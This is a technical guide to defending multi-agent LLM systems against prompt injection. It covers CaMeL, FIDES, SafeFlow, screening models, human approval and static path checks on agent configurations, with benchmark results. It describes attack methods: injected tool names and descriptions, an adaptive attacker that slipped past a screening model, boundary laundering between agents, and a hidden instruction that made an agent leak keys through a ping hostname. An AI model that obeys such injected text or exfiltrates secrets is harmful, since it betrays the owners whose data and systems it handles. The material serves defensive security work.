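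| A reference to text that the worker can pass on but not read | alter the text that the worker passes on | decisions based on the text |
| Free text after screening | write anything that the screener accepts | little |

### Three bits or a whole paragraph

Suppose the reader may answer only with one of eight verdicts on an upgrade, such as "compatible", "needs a newer language version" or "unknown". Each answer then carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Whatever the attacker writes on the page, the worker can receive only one of these eight verdicts, so the owner can test the worker on all of them in advance.

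The limit applies to each report, so ten reports can carry 30 bits. Messages from the worker to the reader can be limited in the same way. If a hijacked worker could send only one of eight fixed questions at a time, it would need at least 43 messages to leak a 128-bit key, ignoring anything it could signal through their timing.

A typed record has several fields, each with its own format. A version field made of three numbers from 0 to 999 has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits. The owner can't test them all, but none of them is a command.

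Now suppose the owner adds a "summary" field of up to 1,000 characters, because release notes often contain a warning that fits in no other field. With 95 printable characters available, the summary can carry about 6,600 bits, enough to hold the false setup step word for word. The strict formats of the other fields no longer help, because the worker reads the whole record.

Even a short name can make an attack succeed. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use tools offered by web pages. A malicious script on the page offered its own tool, with an injection in the tool's description. A filter deleted the description, but the attack still succeeded 70% of the time when the tool's name sounded like an essential step in the task. It never succeeded when the name was irrelevant. A field for package names should therefore accept only names on a list the owner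 has approved.

Ordinary code has to enforce these formats. If the owner only instructs the reader to use them, text in a poisoned page can override that instruction. The gateway should discard any record that doesn't match its format, and its error message to the worker shouldn't repeat the rejected value.

A well-formed value can still be false. The attacker could name an old version with a known security hole, or get the reader to answer "compatible" about a version that breaks the project. The gateway can check some facts against a source the attacker doesn't control, for example by looking up the newest version in the package registry. But the owner then hardly needs the reader for those facts, and the reader's remaining answers are the hardest to check.

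### A plan written before anyone reads the page

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, lets an agent work with untrusted text by dividing the job between two models. A planning model sees only trusted text and decides which tools to call, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds an interpreter, a program that runs the plan and tracks the origin of every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can't give the planning model instructions but can change a value that the plan uses, so the interpreter has to check those values.

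Suppose the owner asks the worker to install the newest stable version of the library and report what changed. In simplified form, the plan might be:

```
notes   = fetch(release_page)
posts   = search("what changed in the library")
version = extract(notes, "newest stable version")
summary = extract(notes + posts, "what changed")
install(library, version)
send(owner, summary)
```

1. The planning model writes this program from the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't read any web page, so no page can add a line.
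2. The interpreter runs the first two lines and stores the results as variables. It tags `notes` with the project's release page and `posts` with the sites that the search found. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. The interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a version number and a summary. The attacker's blog post may deceive this model, but all the model can do is return a value.
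4. The interpreter tags each value with every source behind it. The version comes only from the release page, while the summary also depends on the blog post.
5. Before the installation, the interpreter applies the owner's policy, which might require that the library's name come from the owner and the version from the release page. Both conditions hold, so the installation goes ahead. If the plan had taken the version from the blog posts, the interpreter would have refused.
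6. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks that the recipient comes from the owner's request.

The false setup step can reach the owner in the summary, but no line of the plan would run it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) stresses that this protection depends on the interpreter setting the tags, because a deceived model might otherwise mark its own answer as trusted. The paper also shows that refusals can leak data, since an attacker who can see the arguments of a refused request may learn what the quarantined model read. Showing only the name of the refused tool was harmless in the case the paper analysed.

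The main drawback is that the planning model can't adapt the plan to what the page contains. If the new version really requires a change to a settings file, the plan won't include that change. The planning model can write alternatives in advance, such as different steps for a version that needs a newer language. The page can then influence which alternative runs, but it can't add a new one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this influence branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output beforehand, since it writes code for output it never receives.

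*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) measured both attack success and task completion on a set of newly generated attacks. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 cases, so the 2.5% may represent a single successful attack.

### When each agent is protected but their messages aren't

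CaMeL protects one agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when several protected agents work together. They built a system with a database agent, a notification agent and an orchestrator, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

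The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans because their planning models never saw the database's contents. But the orchestrator included the summary in its instructions to the notification agent. The notification agent treated those instructions as its user's request, so its planning model read the injected command and added a line that sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The same would happen in the running example if the gateway delivered the reader's report to a CaMeL-protected worker as a request from its user.

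They also prove that this problem can arise in any system where agents call other agents as tools, if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can use one tool's result in a request to the next. In such a system, some user request will let the untrusted data shape another agent's plan. This can happen with only two agents, a worker and a reader. If the worker quotes the reader's first answer in its second question, that answer becomes part of the reader's instructions.

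Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One contains instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if it depends on any tool's output. The other holds variables that the receiving agent can pass to its tools but that its planning model can't read. Such a variable is the reference in the fourth row of the table above. For example, the worker could receive an instruction to save the attached text in a file and carry it out without its planning model reading the text.

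To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted injections. They divided its tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks for each model and configuration.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
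| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. The zeros are compatible with true rates of up to 0.4%.

On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

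Even with a strong model, the protection may be worth losing the 14 points shown in the table. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the particular attacks in AgentDojo, which have been public since 2024. *The Devil is in the Context* supports the warning. With a recent model and no defence, none of the existing attacks the paper selected succeeded, but 17.5% of the newly generated ones did.

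### Labels that restrict what an agent may do next

An agent doesn't have to write its whole plan in advance if the system labels what it reads and limits its tools accordingly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, FIDES, built at Microsoft. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, public or secret. Combined data gets the stricter label of each kind. In the running example, release notes are untrusted and public, while a password in the workspace is trusted and secret, so a text that contains both is untrusted and secret.

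A confidentiality label can also list the permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. Another rule, for confidentiality, allows a message only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read the message's contents. An injection can still cause a message under the confidentiality rule, but the rule limits what the message can reveal.

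FIDES hides a result in a variable whenever reading it would make the context's label stricter. The planning model sees the variable's name and continues to choose one step at a time. If the agent read every result directly, its first web page would make its whole context untrusted, and it would lose its consequential tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes FIDES and CaMeL as versions of the dual-model pattern because both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

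When the planning model needs a fact from a hidden variable, it can query a quarantined model and specify the form of the answer. The software that generates the answer then permits only text in that form. FIDES adds the form to the answer's label and ranks forms by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. An owner's policy could accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer as grounds for a consequential action but not an untrusted paragraph. Such a policy endorses untrusted data based on its size, and it still lets through one bit of the attacker's influence.

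However, several yes-or-no answers together have the same label as one, so an agent that asks 30 yes-or-no questions may take in 30 bits. The owner would have to limit the number of questions separately.

The published results date from 2025 and used GPT-4o and o1, so they are now mainly of historical interest. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. Practical attacks got through when the policy checks were switched off, so hiding data wasn't enough protection on its own. When both systems had to obey the policies, FIDES completed more tasks than a basic agent, 8% more using GPT-4o and 16% more using o1. Without the policies, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

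Costa and colleagues don't claim that FIDES stops every leak. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about secret data. FIDES also can't securely finish a job whose steps depend on free text from outside. Their example is a request to complete the tasks in a to-do list, where the agent must read the list to choose its actions. A request to do whatever the release notes require has the same problem.

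### Labels that a model assigns

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies labels across a whole group of agents, with each label describing a kind of risk. Two of the seven labels mark access to sensitive data or credentials, four mark dangerous actions such as sending data out or running code, and one marks attempts to override the agents' instructions. The labels stay with the work through every handoff, message and rewrite. SafeFlow holds back irreversible actions until it has examined the whole chain.

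In one SafeFlow example, one agent reads a configuration file, a second extracts a login token and a third prepares an email to an outside address. Each step could be harmless on its own. SafeFlow blocks the email because the credential label was passed from agent to agent and now applies to a message going outside.

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful jobs from four benchmarks. It reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7% overall, and from 71.8% to 11.8% on the benchmark that covers prompt injection. The agents completed an average of 90.6% of harmless tasks with SafeFlow and 95.0% without it, and the false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 5.9%. Harmful jobs took an average of 8.8 seconds longer and needed 3.7 more model calls.

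The remaining 12.7% comes partly from how SafeFlow gets its labels. Its final rules are ordinary code, but a language model helps find the risks in the request and reconstruct what each agent was doing. If the model misses a credential, the rules can't act on it. The attack success rate averaged 22.7% when attackers tried to hide the labelled evidence or split it among agents, and was 15.4% when they planted false claims of authorisation for SafeFlow's own model to read.

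When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels pass from one agent to another, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8%.

Many of the test jobs were harmful requests from the user, so these figures don't measure how often a web page would reach the worker's shell. SafeFlow permits a dangerous action only if the task needs it and its target is authorised. The attacker in the running example would try to meet the first condition by making the false setup step look necessary.

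### A second model that reads the report first

If the worker has to receive free text, the owner can have another model screen it. In the OpenClaw guide, the content-guard plugin does this. IT-Huset designed it to fail closed, so the worker gets nothing if the screening model doesn't respond within 15 seconds or the owner's access key is missing. A plugin that failed open would deliver the report unchecked, so an attacker could get past it by making the check crash or time out. The drawback of failing closed is that an outage at the screening service stops all research.

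Content-guard has another gap that failing closed doesn't cover. To save money, it sends only the first 50,000 characters to the screening model by default. If the model finds nothing wrong in them, the whole original message goes through under the guide's setup, so the worker would also receive the unscreened remainder. A summary will rarely be that long, but a reader that quotes whole pages could exceed the limit, and an attacker could pad a page to encourage it. The owner can close the gap by refusing any report above the limit.

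The plugin also skips pages that it identifies as Cloudflare challenges, the "checking your browser" screens that some sites show. The guide doesn't specify whether the plugin then delivers or drops the report. If it delivers the report, an attacker could try to imitate such a page.

The screener is also a language model, so the attacker's text can mislead it, and it cannot independently check whether the library requires a given setup step.

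Screening often works well in tests with fixed attacks. Lee and colleagues added a screening model that had no tools, which cut successful attacks through tool descriptions from 69 of 80 to none and those through tool output from 42 of 80 to two. Replacing the tool output with a placeholder, without any model reading it, also left two successful attacks.

They then gave an attacker the screener's instructions and let it learn from each result. It got past the defence in 15 of 16 cases, typically after one rewrite. It moved the lure from the tool's description to its name, which led the agent to use the tool before the check had finished. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, cites similar failures and predicts that persistent attackers will evade any defence that relies on a model to separate instructions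 from data.

Screening is still attractive because it can reduce attacks with little loss of usefulness. In the tests from *The Devil is in the Context*, a filter called PromptArmor reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5% while the agent completed 90% of its tasks, more than three times CaMeL's share. A classifier based on the small language model DeBERTa achieved the same attack success rate, but the agent completed only 40% of its tasks. An owner should therefore test a screener on ordinary reports as well as attacks.

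### When a label is only a request

In CaMeL and FIDES, ordinary code checks the provenance label and blocks disallowed actions, regardless of the model's output. Many frameworks instead show the label to the receiving model and instruct it to be careful.

The operator of the household system in *Agent-to-Agent Communications* counts OpenClaw's sender record as a hard layer of defence and the main agent's instructions for handling such messages as a soft one. The main agent can read the record correctly and still be persuaded. By contrast, OpenClaw applies the limits on commands without consulting the model. When an agent requests a command that isn't on its list, OpenClaw asks the owner over Telegram and refuses if there is no reply.

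Lee and colleagues tested labels as the only defence. Attacks through descriptions succeeded 71 times out of 80 with labels and 69 times without. Attacks through returned text succeeded 38 times with labels and 42 times without. The results show that labelling the sender doesn't help when the danger is in the content, but they don't prove that models ignore labels, because the labels in the test were uninformative. The browser marked the malicious tool as trusted because its script came from the same site as the legitimate ones, and it issued the label before the tool had returned any text.

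### A person at the gate

NanoClaw lets the owner require human approval for messages from one agent to another. When the owner sets a policy on a connection, the gateway holds every message in that direction until the approver named in the policy, or an owner, releases it. If NanoClaw can't reach an approver, it refuses the message. Without a policy, messages pass without approval.

The approver can also reject a message and give a reason, which NanoClaw relays to the agent that sent it. This helps an uncompromised agent correct its work. But if a web page has hijacked the sending agent, that agent could pass the reason to the attacker in a web request. The approver should therefore leave private details out of the reason and not explain which sentence looked suspicious.

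For the library upgrade, an approver who doesn't know the library would have to check the reader's list of steps against the official documentation, which is most of the work the owner hoped to delegate. A narrower question is easier to answer well, so the owner could let routine operations through and require approval only when the worker tries to run any other command.

The list of routine operations that an agent can run without approval needs to be chosen carefully. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could send data out but not for ping, a tool that tests whether another computer responds. An instruction hidden in a code file got Claude to read secret keys and put them in the name of the computer to be tested. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker, and nobody was asked for approval.

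Approvers also tire of frequent requests, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop a long job that has gone wrong, but it comes too late to stop a single command that uploads a key.

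Anthropic has since added an auto mode to Claude Code, in which a model approves or blocks commands in place of the user. The model catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes further than its user intended. It also blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

The 83% measures how often the check catches overeager agents, so it isn't a detection rate for prompt injection. An overeager agent isn't trying to get past the check, whereas an attacker can rewrite a page until its command looks like part of the job. Anthropic says its model-based defences are anchored on what the user wants, which is why they didn't detect anything wrong when its researcher got an employee to paste in a malicious prompt. The owner in the running example asked for the upgrade, so a setup step for the new version would also seem to be what the user wants. Anthropic recommends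 auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

For the upgrade, the owner could have the gateway pass the worker only a version number that matches the package registry, and send the reader's full summary to the owner's chat. If the summary mentions an extra setup step, the owner can look it up in the official documentation before telling the worker to run it. The routine part of the job then needs no approval, and the owner judges only the steps that don't fit in a fixed field.

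## Can a dangerous configuration be caught before the agents start?

The owner in the running example can apply the taint rule by hand to a map of two agents, but probably won't redo the map after every small change. A program can redo it, because the owner declares the agents' tools, mounts and message routes before anything runs. If the program finds a path from outside text to a dangerous tool, the gateway doesn't start the agents.

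### Searching for a path

The check needs the map of agents, folders, memory stores and chats, plus a node for each untrusted source and each privileged tool. A fetch tool adds an edge from the web to the agent that has it, and a shell adds an edge from the agent to the shell. A read-only mount adds an edge from the folder to the agent, while a writable one adds edges in both directions. Permission for one agent to ask another a question also adds edges in both directions between them.

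```
check(config):
    graph = build_graph(config)
    queue = all untrusted sources in graph
    for each source in queue: parent[source] = none

    while queue is not empty:
        u = remove the first node from queue
        for each edge u -> v:
            if the edge is endorsed, or v is already in parent: skip it
            parent[v] = u
            if v is a privileged tool:
                refuse to start; print the path back from v
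            add v to queue

    start the agents
```

The search spreads out from the sources one step at a time and records the node from which it reached each new one, so it can print the whole path. It skips any node it has already reached, so it finishes even if the graph contains cycles. Each node enters the queue at most once and the search examines each edge at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of edges, written O(V + E).

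Giving each shared folder its own node keeps the graph small. If 20 agents can all read and write one folder, the graph needs 40 edges for it. Connecting every pair of agents directly would take 380.

An edge should count as endorsed only if ordinary code enforces the restriction on what passes through it. If writing "endorsed" in the configuration were enough, the owner's quickest way to remove an error would be to add that word.

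### One added permission

Suppose the owner has adopted the cautious arrangement for the library upgrade, in which the worker receives only a checked version number from the reader. In an invented notation, the configuration is:

```
reader:
  tools:   web_search, web_fetch, send_message
  mounts:  scratch (writable)
  sends:   version number -> worker     [format enforced by gateway]
           free text -> owner's chat with reader
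worker:
  tools:   shell, send_message
  mounts:  workspace (writable)
  sends:   free text -> reader
           free text -> owner's chat with worker
trusted:   owner, package registry, project repository
```

This passes. The search reaches the reader, its scratch folder and the owner's chat with the reader, then runs out of edges.

The owner later wants to keep longer reports with the project and gives the reader a writable mount of `workspace/notes`. The change adds no tool and no message route, but the next start fails:

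```
REFUSED TO START: text from the public web can reach a shell.

  public web
    -> reader            tool: web_fetch
    -> workspace/notes   mount: writable by reader    [NEW]
    -> worker            mount: workspace contains workspace/notes
    -> shell             tool: shell

To remove this path, remove the reader's mount of workspace/notes
or the worker's shell.
```

The message shows which line changed, because an operator who reads only "unsafe configuration" may look for the switch that turns the check off.

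The program also has to recognise that one mounted folder is inside the other. If it compared only their names, it would treat the folders as unconnected and start the agents. Comparing every pair of mounts takes quadratic time, but 100 mounts make only 4,950 pairs.

The same mount creates a second danger that this search misses. The reader can now read the project's notes and send them out in a web request without using a shell. To find such thefts, the program has to run another search, from each tainted agent that can read private data to any outside destination.

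### AgentFlow's 238 projects

Many systems have no single configuration file to check. Developers who build agents with a framework spread the configuration through their source code, where one line gives an agent its tools and another lets it hand work to a second agent. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collects this information from Python code written for any of five frameworks and builds a graph from it. In the paper's example, a research agent with web search can hand work to an operations agent that sends email, and the two share a stored session. A conventional code analyser can miss the handover and the shared session because neither is an ordinary function call.

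AgentFlow reports a risk when prompt text can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the agent's text can enter the tool's arguments. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 GitHub projects, and it reported 4,357 risks in 238 of them (4.4%). In 129 of those 238 projects, the sensitive tool could send data out, and in 41 it could run commands or code, which is closest to the worker's case.

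Two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 of the reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, AgentFlow had found a real path but mislabelled the tool at the end of it. For example, it had labelled as dangerous some tools that only read files and calculators that couldn't run general code.

The researchers also examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The miss rate for the whole collection can't be calculated from this sample alone, because it also depends on how many such agents the 5,399 projects contain.

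Even a confirmed report describes a possible path rather than a demonstrated attack. The search starts from prompts and instructions, which may contain only the user's own words. As published, the query also counts paths where a person must approve the tool call.

AgentFlow's median analysis took 14 seconds, fast enough to run after every change. But it doesn't cover finished products such as OpenClaw, so it would help someone who writes an agent system more than someone who installs one.

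### ACaM and tools that do more than they declare

A graph built from declarations is correct only if each tool does what its description claims. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that returns a forecast but also sends a credentials file to an outside server. The paper's program, also called ACaM, examines each tool's Python code to work out what the tool can do. It uses conventional analysis where it can and a language model for questions of meaning, such as whether a test of the user's role is a permission check. The model's answers can't override what the analysis has established.

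ACaM tracks theft by following secrets to outside destinations, and separately tracks injection by following untrusted text into an agent's memory, shared state or context window. A single scale from public to secret couldn't track both. Web text is public, the lowest level, so mixing it with a password would produce text labelled secret, with no record that part of it came from an untrusted source.

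Some leaks appear only when two tools run in the same agent, so reviewing each tool separately would miss them. In another of the paper's examples, a news tool stores its access token in shared state, and a preferences tool sends everything in that state to a different server.

Santra and colleagues planted hidden leaks of this kind in 14 test agents and compared ACaM with language models that read the code unaided. The models usually identified the secret and where it leaked out, but 40% of the time they failed to give every step in between, compared with 7% for ACaM. An owner who asks a chatbot to review a configuration should expect the same weakness. The steps in the middle are also the hardest for a person to spot.

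On 43 real agents without planted leaks, ACaM found 123 critical paths, of which 107 led to code execution and 16 exposed secrets. The researchers confirmed all 123 by reading the code. They built working exploits for ten of the critical and high-severity findings, six of which ran arbitrary code. Three of those six needed an attacker who could already write files on the machine, which is outside the threat model here.

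ACaM also found about 1,800 less severe paths, but a model-based agent checked these, accepting 99.4% of the high-severity candidates and 98.4% of the medium-severity ones. Those figures measure one program's agreement with another, so they are much weaker evidence than the manual review.

Of these paths, 1,692 were for indirect prompt injection, an average of 39 per agent. If a check blocked startup for every such path, owners would soon disable it. A more practical check would block startup only when a path ends at a privileged tool or carries private data out, and would list the rest in a report.

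ACaM marks code that it can't analyse as unknown rather than safe, which is a good rule for any such check. However, it assumes that files aren't secret if a program builds their names while running. This avoids a large number of false alarms but may miss some leaks. Its method for ordering the analysis also leaves out components that pass data in a loop. None of the 43 agents contained such a loop, but two agents that read and write the same folder could form one.

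### Toxic flow analysis

The owner of an installed assistant often adds tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called MCP servers offer tools to an agent. In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, announced toxic flow analysis for these systems and released a preview in its scanner, MCP-scan. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way of sending that data out. Every tool in the sequence may be working as its developer intended.

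This is Willison's trifecta expressed as a path, so, like the trifecta, it misses an injected command that only deletes the workspace. Snyk offered the analysis as an experimental option, and the consultancy Thoughtworks considers it promising but "still in its early stages".

Snyk's current tool, *Agent Scan*, searches the owner's configuration files for agents and MCP servers, then connects to the servers to retrieve their tool descriptions. To connect to a server on the owner's computer, it has to run the command in the configuration, so a malicious command could do damage during the scan. In interactive use, Agent Scan shows the command and asks for consent first, and the owner should read it before agreeing.

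Tool descriptions may also be wrong. Santra and colleagues cite studies that found a mismatch between a tool's description and its code in 10% to 13% of cases. A scanner that relies on descriptions can find a dangerous combination of accurately described tools, but it may miss a tool that is described as a weather service but steals credentials.

OpenClaw also has a command of its own, `openclaw security audit`, for finding risky settings in an installation.

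### Checks on a single mount

Some settings, such as mounting the host's Docker socket in a container, are dangerous whatever the rest of the graph contains. A program can check for these settings without searching the graph for a path, as long as the agents can't change its rules.

NanoClaw keeps its list of permitted mounts outside the project folder, where containers can't reach it. If the list doesn't exist, NanoClaw allows no extra mounts. Only a command on the host can change which mounts an agent requests, and according to NanoClaw, the gateway applies these rules each time it starts a container:

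1. The mount's location inside the container must be a relative path without ".." or a colon, so that it can't point outside its assigned folder or add an option to the Docker command.
2. The gateway follows any symbolic links to find the real host directory, which must exist.
3. The real path must not match a blocked pattern, such as `.ssh` or `credentials`. The owner can add patterns but can't remove the standard ones.
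4. The real path must lie inside a directory on the owner's list.
5. The mount is read-only unless both the request and the owner's list allow writing.

If a mount breaks a rule, NanoClaw records the reason and starts the container without that mount, which leaves the agent with less access. It refuses to start an agent whose network lockdown has failed, which makes sense because running without the lockdown would give the agent more access.

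Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw originally passed mount and network settings to Docker without checking them, on the assumption that only a trusted operator could have written them. The developers fixed this by adding 691 lines of code and deleting six. The researchers recommend a mandatory check whenever OpenClaw creates a container. It would block mounts of sensitive host directories, turn the network off by default, and block any setting that disables Linux's additional security filters. A check at that point catches a bad setting whether it came from a mistaken owner, a malicious plugin or a hijacked agent.

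### How OpenClaw's check accepted a parent directory

In July 2026, The Hacker News reported three serious flaws in OpenClaw, all fixed in version 2026.6.6. One was in the mount check, which rejected certain directories, such as the one with the owner's SSH keys, but accepted directories that contained them. Mounting `/home` therefore exposed every user's keys, and mounting `/var` exposed the Docker socket.

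Chinmohan Nayak, who found the flaws, says an attacker could use them to run code on the host, starting with a WhatsApp message and no earlier access. The mount flaw would help at the end of such an attack by giving a sandboxed process the owner's credentials or control of Docker. The message alone can't mount anything, because a setting has to request the mount. This fits the maintainers' statement that the practical effect depends on the configuration and on whether less trusted input can reach the affected code. The other two flaws involved an incomplete list of forbidden inputs in the code that filters the environment for commands on the host.

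A correct test compares the paths in both directions. After resolving the requested directory and each blocked directory to their real locations, the program should refuse the mount if the two are the same or if either contains the other. For a blocked directory `/home/ann/.ssh`, the results are:

| Requested mount | Relation to the blocked directory | One-way test | Two-way test |
|---|---|---|---|
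| `/home/ann/.ssh` | the same | refuses | refuses |
| `/home/ann/.ssh/old` | inside it | refuses | refuses |
| `/home` | contains it | accepts | refuses |
| `/home/ann/project` | neither contains the other | accepts | accepts |

The program should compare whole folder names, because a plain text comparison could treat `/home/ann` as a parent of `/home/anna`.

Published accounts conflict over whether OpenClaw's code tested for parents of blocked directories. Suwansathit and colleagues print the February repair with this test included, which means OpenClaw would already have refused `/var`. Nayak states that the function never made the test. The code may have changed in between, or the printed listing may simplify it.

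The same check had already failed in another way. GCVE's *GHSA-M8V2-6WWH-R4GC* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.23. If the last part of a requested path didn't exist yet, OpenClaw didn't properly follow symbolic links earlier in the path, so the path could appear to be inside a permitted folder but lead outside it. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25472 · Npm · Openclaw*, the repaired check resolves the path from the nearest existing parent, then compares the result with both the permitted and the blocked directories.

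A list of permitted directories is safer than a list of blocked ones because a directory the owner forgets to list stays closed. The entries still need to be narrow. If an owner permitted `/home`, NanoClaw's documented rules would allow a request for `/home/ann`, including the SSH keys inside, because the blocked patterns apply to the path of the mount and not to the files below it. The owner should permit individual project folders and keep passwords out of them.

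### What the configuration file doesn't reveal

The path search can only be as accurate as its graph. In the sample configuration, the owner marked the package registry as trusted, so the search misses any attack that arrives in a package. The graph also has no edge for the owner, who might paste the reader's summary into the worker's chat.

Whether a report is a false alarm can depend on the attacker's access. The largest group of false alarms in ACaM's tests came from files that only the developers could normally change. If an attacker could write to those files, the same reports would describe real attack paths.

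Tools and agents can also appear after the check. An MCP server may change its tools or their descriptions without any change to the owner's configuration. An agent may start another agent for a single task, as OpenClaw allows. AgentFlow missed some risks because the program attached tools while running. The gateway can run the check again before it delivers the first message to a new agent or lets any agent use a new tool. Or the owner can declare the most access that any new agent may receive, and the check can treat such an agent as already present.

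Precedence rules, which decide which of two conflicting settings applies, cause errors of another kind. These examples come from OpenClaw and from IT-Huset's guide.

| What the owner writes | What OpenClaw does |
|---|---|
| allows a tool for one agent but denies it globally | denies the tool to every agent |
| sets stricter Docker options for one agent, but uses one container for all sessions | ignores that agent's options |
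| lists extra mounts for the sandboxed browser | replaces the general list of mounts for the browser instead of adding to it |
| allows a tool for a sandboxed agent, but not in the separate list for sandboxes | withholds the tool |
| fills in sandbox options but leaves the sandbox mode at its default | runs the tools on the host |

A check that read the first row literally would report a path that doesn't exist. The mistake in the second row is more dangerous, because the check would approve a restriction that OpenClaw ignores. The check should therefore use the settings that apply after all precedence rules, preferably by calling the gateway's own code for combining them. A separate copy of the rules could become wrong when the gateway is updated.

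A declared sandbox may also be missing because of a bug. IT-Huset runs its search agent outside the sandbox because one way of delegating work failed when both agents were sandboxed. The guide documents this, but an owner who makes such a change to get a job running may forget to reverse it.

### Rechecking the configuration and testing the running system

The gateway should run the check at every start and before it accepts any change to an agent, tool, mount or route. It should then apply the version it checked without reading the file again, because an agent with write access might be able to change the file in between. A failed check should leave the previous configuration in force, so a mistake in one line doesn't stop the whole system.

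Repeating the search takes little computation. When the owner adds an edge, the program can keep its earlier results and continue from the new edge, because adding an edge never makes a tainted node clean. If the owner removes an edge, the program has to start again, because a node may have lost its only route to an outside source.

For tools outside the owner's control, the check can store a fingerprint of each tool's description, a short code that changes when the text does. *MCP-Scan* (2025), a personal blog post, describes doing this before each deployment and reports that a scan takes about three seconds. The check detects changes to the description, but not to the code behind it. A server could also change its description between scans, so the gateway would have to compare fingerprints whenever it connects.

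A running system can also differ from its configuration file, even when the file is correct, a problem known as configuration drift. NanoClaw keeps its list of permitted mounts in memory, so if an owner removes a directory from the file, the directory stays permitted until the service restarts. OpenClaw's `openclaw sandbox recreate` command deletes existing containers so the next ones use the current settings. An owner who tightens the settings and skips this step may still be running a container with the old ones.

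OpenClaw's `sandbox explain` command shows the sandbox mode, mounts and tool rules that apply to a given agent or session, and the owner can compare them with the approved configuration. The owner can also use Docker to list each running container's mounts and networks, which is a more independent check because it doesn't depend on how OpenClaw interprets its configuration file.

The owner can also test the limits directly. IT-Huset suggests asking the main agent to search the web, which it should be unable to do. But a model may decline to use a tool it has, which would make the test appear to succeed. A small script that attempts the forbidden actions is a better test. The script could try to contact a test server that isn't on the allowlist, open a harmless marker file in the owner's home directory, and look for the Docker socket, all from inside the worker's container. It could also send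 a message in the wrong format from the reader to the worker through the gateway. If any attempt succeeds, the gateway should stop the agents and report which limit failed.
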